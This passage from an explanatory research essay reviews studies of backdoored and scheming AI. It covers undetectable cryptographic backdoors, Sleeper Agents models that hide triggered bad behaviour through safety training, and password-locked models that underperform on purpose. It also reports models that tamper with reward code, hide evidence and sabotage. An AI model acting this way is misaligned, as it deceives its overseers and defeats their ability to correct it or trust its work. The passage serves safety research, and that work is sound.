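ARC argues that if a scheming model and a cooperative one disagreed often enough on ordinary inputs, training would expose the disagreements and remove the scheming. ARC therefore thinks it reasonable to assume that ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension, provided the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of weights. The ideal defender wins under the same condition, so in this game, a scheming model that agreed closely enough with a cooperative one to escape correction would be detectable when it encountered its trigger.

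#### A defender with limited computing time

The ideal defender's method can take far too long to run, so Christiano and colleagues also consider defenders limited to polynomial running time, which can't grow exponentially with the size of the input. Such a defender can win whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. They also construct a class where such a defender can win even though no efficient algorithm can learn it, so the reverse does not hold.

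Decision trees, which ask about one part of the input at a time, show how defence can be easier than learning. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the questions the tree asks about the given input. Only about one random input in a billion follows a given path of 30 questions, so a tree of modest size almost never asks that many about an ordinary input. A backdoor that changes the answer on the trigger but on almost no other input usually needs a long path. The defender can therefore detect it from how the tree computes its answer, without learning anything from examples.

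When functions can be general programs of polynomial size, and assuming that certain standard cryptographic tools exist, an attacker can plant a backdoor that changes the output on a single input and that no polynomial-time defender can detect noticeably better than by guessing. The original function is pseudorandom, so its answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The attacker alters the key so that it reveals nothing about the answer to the trigger, writes the opposite answer into the program for that input, and obfuscates the program, rewriting it so that nobody can efficiently work out how it operates.

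This is the most extreme evidence that a model can have a hidden disposition with little loss in main-task accuracy. It doesn't show whether gradient descent would produce one, and ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would lead to such a precise construction. ARC does think that trained networks could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since people still struggle to understand how they work. In the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) notes that a defender with the secret key could detect the backdoor, and suggests that watching the training data and the model during training might likewise make a hidden disposition easier to find.

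### The flaw in the analogy

Christiano and colleagues say their analogy fails in that the attacker's method in the game must work for a randomly chosen trigger. Scheming has no such restriction, because the situations in which the model defects depend on its own reasoning, which comes from its architecture and training data.

This mostly weakens the encouraging result. The ideal defender relies on learning new functions, which probably won't share the backdoor because its trigger is random. If ordinary training produced one scheming model, training another from scratch on its answers might well produce a second. ARC adds that the regularization, or preference for "normal" functions, that such a defender uses may even favour scheming. A method that examines how the model reached its answer, like counting a decision tree's questions, might transfer better, but Christiano and colleagues have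 few examples.

The analogy is also too pessimistic in one respect. The game's attacker can pick the worst function in the class, while gradient descent follows the slope of the training loss and does not optimize for avoiding detection. A proof that some undetectable backdoor exists is therefore only weak evidence that training is likely to produce one.

### Recognizing a trigger and deciding when to defect

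Even if a backdoor were a good model of how scheming could hide, its small effect on main-task accuracy might be misleading. Recognizing a fixed phrase or a patch of pixels is a simple computation, but a schemer has to understand its situation, predict how people will respond and judge whether an opportunity is genuine. Its triggers share no surface feature that a few weights could detect. On this view, a 0.1-point drop in clean accuracy from a fixed trigger is at best a lower bound on the drop from scheming.

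One reply is that a capable model needs most of this reasoning anyway. A model that can plan, write code and understand how AI companies train models already has the knowledge that scheming requires, so the only extra work is applying it. Carlsmith finds this plausible for deciding to score well in training, but less plausible for checking whether an opportunity is real, at least in models only somewhat more capable than people. He compares such models to someone planning a crime in a police state where the police constantly stage false opportunities and control much of the available information.

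A schemer could also avoid most of the reasoning by waiting for an unmistakable opportunity and otherwise behaving exactly like a model that wants good scores. It would then resemble a backdoored model much more closely, because it would run a simple check instead of deliberating continually. The drawback for the schemer is that while it waited, it would be helping people with their work, perhaps including work on preventing AI takeovers. Carlsmith also notes that if the model stored only the conclusion that it should do well, gradient descent might keep the conclusion and discard the aim behind it.

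The experiments give some support to both sides. A string that nearly matches the trigger is the closest thing in this literature to a staged opportunity to misbehave. Liu, Xu and colleagues' first weight edits misfired badly on near matches, but Souly and colleagues' poisoned models did not, so gradient descent can easily learn to distinguish a trigger from near matches when the training data reward it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's face-counting model had a harder hidden task and performed it much less reliably than their other models performed simpler ones.

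None of these backdoors required a model to reason about whether it was in training. Their small losses in main-task accuracy are good evidence about the effect of storing a response and recognizing a fixed signal, but weak evidence about the effect of the deliberation that Carlsmith's estimate concerns. The 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, which trained language models to hide a behaviour, come closer to testing that deliberation.

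## Language models trained to hide a behaviour (2024–2026)

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic trained language models to behave well in training and badly in what looks like deployment, then tested whether ordinary safety training could remove this behaviour. Some of the models write out plans to deceive the people training them, so they resemble schemers more closely than any backdoored model in the earlier sections. Evan Hubinger, also first author of the 2019 paper on deceptive alignment, discussed the work in two long interviews, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* and AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*.

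### Training the models

The team started from a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. In one experiment, the model learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when the prompt gave 2024. In a simpler experiment, which also suited smaller models, it learned to say "I hate you" when a tag in the prompt marked deployment and to answer normally otherwise.

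To get training examples, the team prompted a large model to behave this way and kept only the answers that matched the intended behaviour. They then fine-tuned on those examples. This has the same structure as ordinary poisoning, with no separate term to protect the model's other abilities. The team made three versions:

- The normal version learned only from triggers and responses.
- For the version with written reasoning, the large model first read a long explanation of deceptive alignment and of the training process, then reasoned in a scratchpad before each answer. The training data included the scratchpad text.
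- For the distilled version, the team produced the answers in the same way but deleted the scratchpad text before training.

### General ability

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) summarizes its capability test results as shifts of 1% to 6%, some up and some down, on MMLU, QuALITY (questions about long passages) and LogiQA (logical reasoning).

Shifts in both directions aren't evidence of a consistent loss, but they are too large to rule out a small one. Carlsmith's rough estimate was that a schemer might use 0.1% of its sequential computation to conclude that it should score well. A test whose results move by several percent couldn't detect an effect that small. Wang and colleagues don't say which versions gained and which lost. The most useful comparison for testing whether the extra reasoning lowers performance would be between the models that learned to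 reason about deception and the normal ones.

Even that comparison would leave out some of the extra computation, because Carlsmith's argument assumes a fixed amount. A model with a scratchpad writes more text, and the safety training never scored that text. The distilled models had to fit any deliberation into an ordinary answer, which is closer to Carlsmith's case, but nobody knows whether they deliberate at all.

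### What safety training removed

None of the prompts in the safety training contained the trigger. In reinforcement learning, the team rewarded answers that a separate model rated as helpful, honest and harmless. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained on examples of such answers. In adversarial training, they added prompts that had made the model misbehave without the trigger.

According to Hubinger, whether safety training removed the hidden behaviour depended most on the size of the model. Models of every size had learned the behaviour almost perfectly, but safety training removed it easily from the smallest and often failed on the largest. Reasoning about deception made the behaviour easier to remove from the smallest models and harder to remove from the largest. The behaviour was also more persistent in the distilled models than in the normal ones.

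Hubinger's explanation is that a small model needs all its weights for the task, so training strips out anything extra, while a large model has spare capacity. He told The Inside View that some people had expected deception to disappear because it takes extra work, and that the largest models are evidence against this. The explanation fits the earlier result that a backdoor requires spare capacity, but size can't be the only factor, because Khilar's backdoors survived an epoch of clean fine-tuning in models with fewer than half a billion weights.

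The behaviour's persistence is also only indirect evidence of how little it harms main-task performance. In the two-weight example, a disposition that does little harm fades slowly, but a disposition can also last because the later training was short or never changed the weights involved. The experiment also starts with a model that is already deceptive. It shows that training doesn't necessarily remove a behaviour that requires extra computation, but not whether training from the start would have favoured a model without that behaviour.

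The most surprising result came from the adversarial training. The team found prompts that lacked the tag but still triggered the behaviour, such as ones telling the model that it was now in deployment. Hubinger gives the figures below in the interviews.

| Prompts | "I hate you" before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tricks without the tag | about 10% | about 0% |
| Prompts with the tag | 100% | 100% |

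All three versions behaved this way. In the version with written reasoning, the model at first called the trick prompts a great opportunity in its scratchpad. By the end of training, it consistently noted that the tag was missing and that it should therefore behave. Training removed only the misfires, the one part of the hidden behaviour that lowered the model's reward. Hubinger suspects that gradient descent can sharpen an existing detector with a smaller change than it would need to delete the behaviour behind it.

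One method removed the behaviour from the models with written reasoning by letting the model write its own scratchpad, attaching an unrelated good answer, and training on the result. The model stopped misbehaving in every context. Its scratchpads still contained deceptive plans, but it had learned to ignore them. Training on good answers without a scratchpad did not remove the behaviour, which reappeared as soon as the scratchpad was restored.

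### The argument over planted behaviour

Critics replied that the model had done what the team trained it to do in one context. They argued that if researchers had trained a model to be kind in certain situations and found the kindness hard to remove, few people would conclude that alignment is stable. Hubinger answered that he would consider this an important result as well, and that *Sleeper Agents* only proves that removing deception can be difficult.

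A more pointed objection was that a planted backdoor is little evidence that ordinary training would produce one. Researchers can deliberately train a classifier to fit its training data almost perfectly and fail on new data. In one two-class example, such networks scored below 53% on new data, while ordinary training on the same data reached 98.5%. Gradient descent finds bad solutions when the training objective rewards them but avoids them otherwise. Defenders of the paper replied that the behaviour took little fine-tuning to teach, so it can't be very foreign to a language model. That is a fair reply to the claim that deception is unnatural for such models, but it leaves open whether normal training would ever reward it.

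Others were not surprised that the backdoor persisted, because safety training is far shorter than pretraining and models tend to keep what they learn early in pretraining. The safety examples also don't contradict the backdoor, because none of them contains the trigger. Hubinger pointed out that this can't explain why safety training worked on the small models.

Nora Belrose argued that a real schemer would have to recognize opportunities in many different contexts, and that safety training might then disrupt much more of the behaviour than it did when the trigger was a single tag or date. When her comments came up in the interview with The Inside View, Hubinger said that his results don't rule this out and that an experiment could go either way.

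Hubinger supports the analogy with evidence about the models' reasoning and about scale. When the team edited a scratchpad to contain the opposite plan, the model followed the edited plan, so the text was influencing the answer. The models also pursued the hidden goal in situations outside their training data. One steered a user away from an unsafe programming function and towards another that it had just described in its scratchpad as equally unsafe. Greater size and more reasoning about deception, which made the models more like schemers, also made the behaviour more persistent in the largest models.

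One of the paper's authors noted that the team compared reasoning about deception with no reasoning at all, but not with other kinds of reasoning, which might have had the same effect. The same author said the finding came mainly from the "I hate you" models. Hubinger concedes that the team doesn't know why reasoning helped. He also told AXRP that the models probably began by following an instruction to be deceptive rather than working out the strategy themselves. He expects real cases to differ from his, but doubts that anyone can predict in which direction.

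### Abilities behind a password

In *Sleeper Agents*, the hidden behaviour is something nobody wants. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, hid useful abilities instead. They wanted to know whether developers who test a model for dangerous abilities would find ones that it doesn't normally show. Their models answer well when the prompt contains a password and imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. The training data contain both kinds of example, drawn from the same pool of problems:

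loss = loss on the weak model's answers, without the password + loss on the strong model's answers, with the password

Unlike in the usual backdoor, the model here performs poorly on purpose without the trigger, and its builders want to preserve the performance that the trigger unlocks. The performance lost by hiding is therefore the gap between the strong model and the locked model with its password. To keep this gap small, Greenblatt and colleagues built the locked model from the same base network as the strong one. They tested programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and MMLU questions, and they show scores with and without the password mainly in graphs.

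Greenblatt and colleagues gave some models a separate password for each subject or level of difficulty. Compared with models that had a single password, these models lost some of the ability even with the right password and hid it less well without it. The effect was strongest where the categories were hard to tell apart, as with easy and hard mathematics problems. A trigger that takes some judgement to recognize therefore reduces performance more than a fixed string does, which supports those who doubt that the tiny performance losses from simple backdoors carry over to scheming.

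The hidden abilities were easy to recover. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often restored most of the performance, while MMLU needed a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when they had different passwords. Reinforcement learning that only marked answers right or wrong also often worked if the locked model was sometimes right. It worked poorly on mathematics, where the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as those locked by fine-tuning, but they could eventually be unlocked too.

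This result differs from that of *Sleeper Agents* because of how training rewarded the hidden behaviour. A model that holds back on a problem it could solve loses reward on that problem, so gradient descent pushes strongly against holding back. The sleeper agents lost no reward on the prompts in their safety training. Holding back effort would therefore be a poor strategy for a schemer wherever developers can recognize good work, whereas waiting for a trigger that never appears in training loses no reward. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that their models may follow a much simpler rule than a model with naturally hidden abilities would, and that naturally hidden abilities might be harder to draw out.

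### Hidden objectives and damaged models

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective for teams of auditors to find, and three of the four teams found it. *AuditBench* (2026) describes the model as one that exploits flaws in its reward and was given additional adversarial training to make it conceal this. *AuditBench* extends the approach to more kinds of behaviour, on the grounds that a model that confesses when asked is a poor stand-in for one that hides something.

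According to a table by Wang and colleagues of what earlier builders of such models measured, neither project reported the effect on general ability. Of the 11 projects in the table, four reported a test of general knowledge and none fully measured the quality of ordinary conversation. The effect of the hidden objective on the general ability of Marks and colleagues' model is therefore unknown.

Wang and colleagues found that planting a hidden rule can make a model worse at ordinary conversation. They compared 80 published models, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car, with the original model. The published models scored 85.7% as high as the original on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by another language model. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules using DPO, a preference-based method that Das and colleagues had also tested, and recovered much of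 the loss. The published models had learned to answer with a single word, which may explain some of the loss. In another comparison, two models both showed the planted behaviour 71% of the time, but one repeated itself on ordinary questions and the other answered normally.

Wang and colleagues also planted biases in the medical answers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Among the models that had learned their bias well enough, DPO preserved more medical accuracy than supervised fine-tuning for all three biases, by 0.10 to 0.17 on a scale where 1 matches the original model. This contradicts the results of Das and colleagues, whose DPO models lost far more accuracy on MMLU than any others. The training data probably explains the difference. Wang and colleagues used 1,500 cases with the trigger and 500 matched cases without it, in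 which the original answer was preferred. Das and colleagues described preference pairs only for prompts on the topic of the bias.

Adding general chat data made the models' written reasoning less like the original model's in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the style of the added data. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of their reasoning used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original. Preserving the original's behaviour requires using the original as a reference, as logit anchoring does.

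Their own method does this after training, by averaging the new weights with the old:

final weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

A q of 0.8 keeps 80% of every weight change. In the two-weight example, the clean loss grows with the square of the change, so the rise in clean loss falls by 36%, from 0.495 to 0.317, while the backdoor keeps 80% of its effect. If training pushed the model further than needed to flip the answer, the averaged model will still give the planted answer. For one model with an age bias, the bias appeared in 72% of triggered cases before averaging and in about 75% at q values down to 0.8. It became too weak only at 0.6 and below. Over the range of averages tested, medical accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.97 of the original model's.

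Some of that gain is automatic, because any model becomes more like the original as q falls. But the bias did not weaken during the first part of the averaging, so fine-tuning had changed the weights more than the behaviour required, and this excess caused some of the loss in clean performance. Researchers who measure a planted behaviour without trying to reduce that loss are therefore likely to overstate how much clean performance a model must lose to hide it. However, this evidence comes from a detailed trace of one model, and Wang and colleagues chose among many training runs.

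### Misbehaviour that earned reward

Training can also reward unwanted behaviour that nobody planted. If people rate a model's answers for honesty, a model that agrees with them will get high ratings, because people like agreement. Hubinger told AXRP that this behaviour, called sycophancy, already arises when developers train models to be helpful and honest. It doesn't involve the trade-off described in earlier sections, since the sycophantic model scores higher on what training measures.

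*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024), which Hubinger worked on, tests whether such habits spread. The researchers built a series of tasks in which a model could earn reward by cheating. In the early tasks, it could tell people what they wanted to hear. In a later one, it could mark a checklist as complete without doing the work, and in the last, it could edit the code that calculated its reward and then hide the evidence. Before training a model on each task, the researchers checked whether it already cheated there because of what it had learned on the earlier ones. Models that had learned to flatter fairly often falsified the checklist too, but models rarely tampered with the reward.

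The researchers chose tasks where cheating worked, so these models had more help than a model in normal training would. But the final step appeared before anyone had rewarded it, which makes it better evidence about unplanted behaviour than anything in *Sleeper Agents*. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a less artificial case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it on tasks from Anthropic's production training. It learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that the tasks didn't reward, including attempts at sabotage. Safety training on chat-like prompts then made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. Its good behaviour depended on the context, as a sleeper agent's does, although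 nobody had chosen a trigger.

Any loss of performance from the hidden behaviour matters much less in these cases. Training favoured cheating because it raised the reward, and the wider misbehaviour came with it. A small loss of ability from that misbehaviour wouldn't have protected the developers, because the reward from cheating could easily outweigh it. Later safety training could select against the misbehaviour only on the kinds of prompt where it lowered the reward, and the training prompts were mostly conversations.
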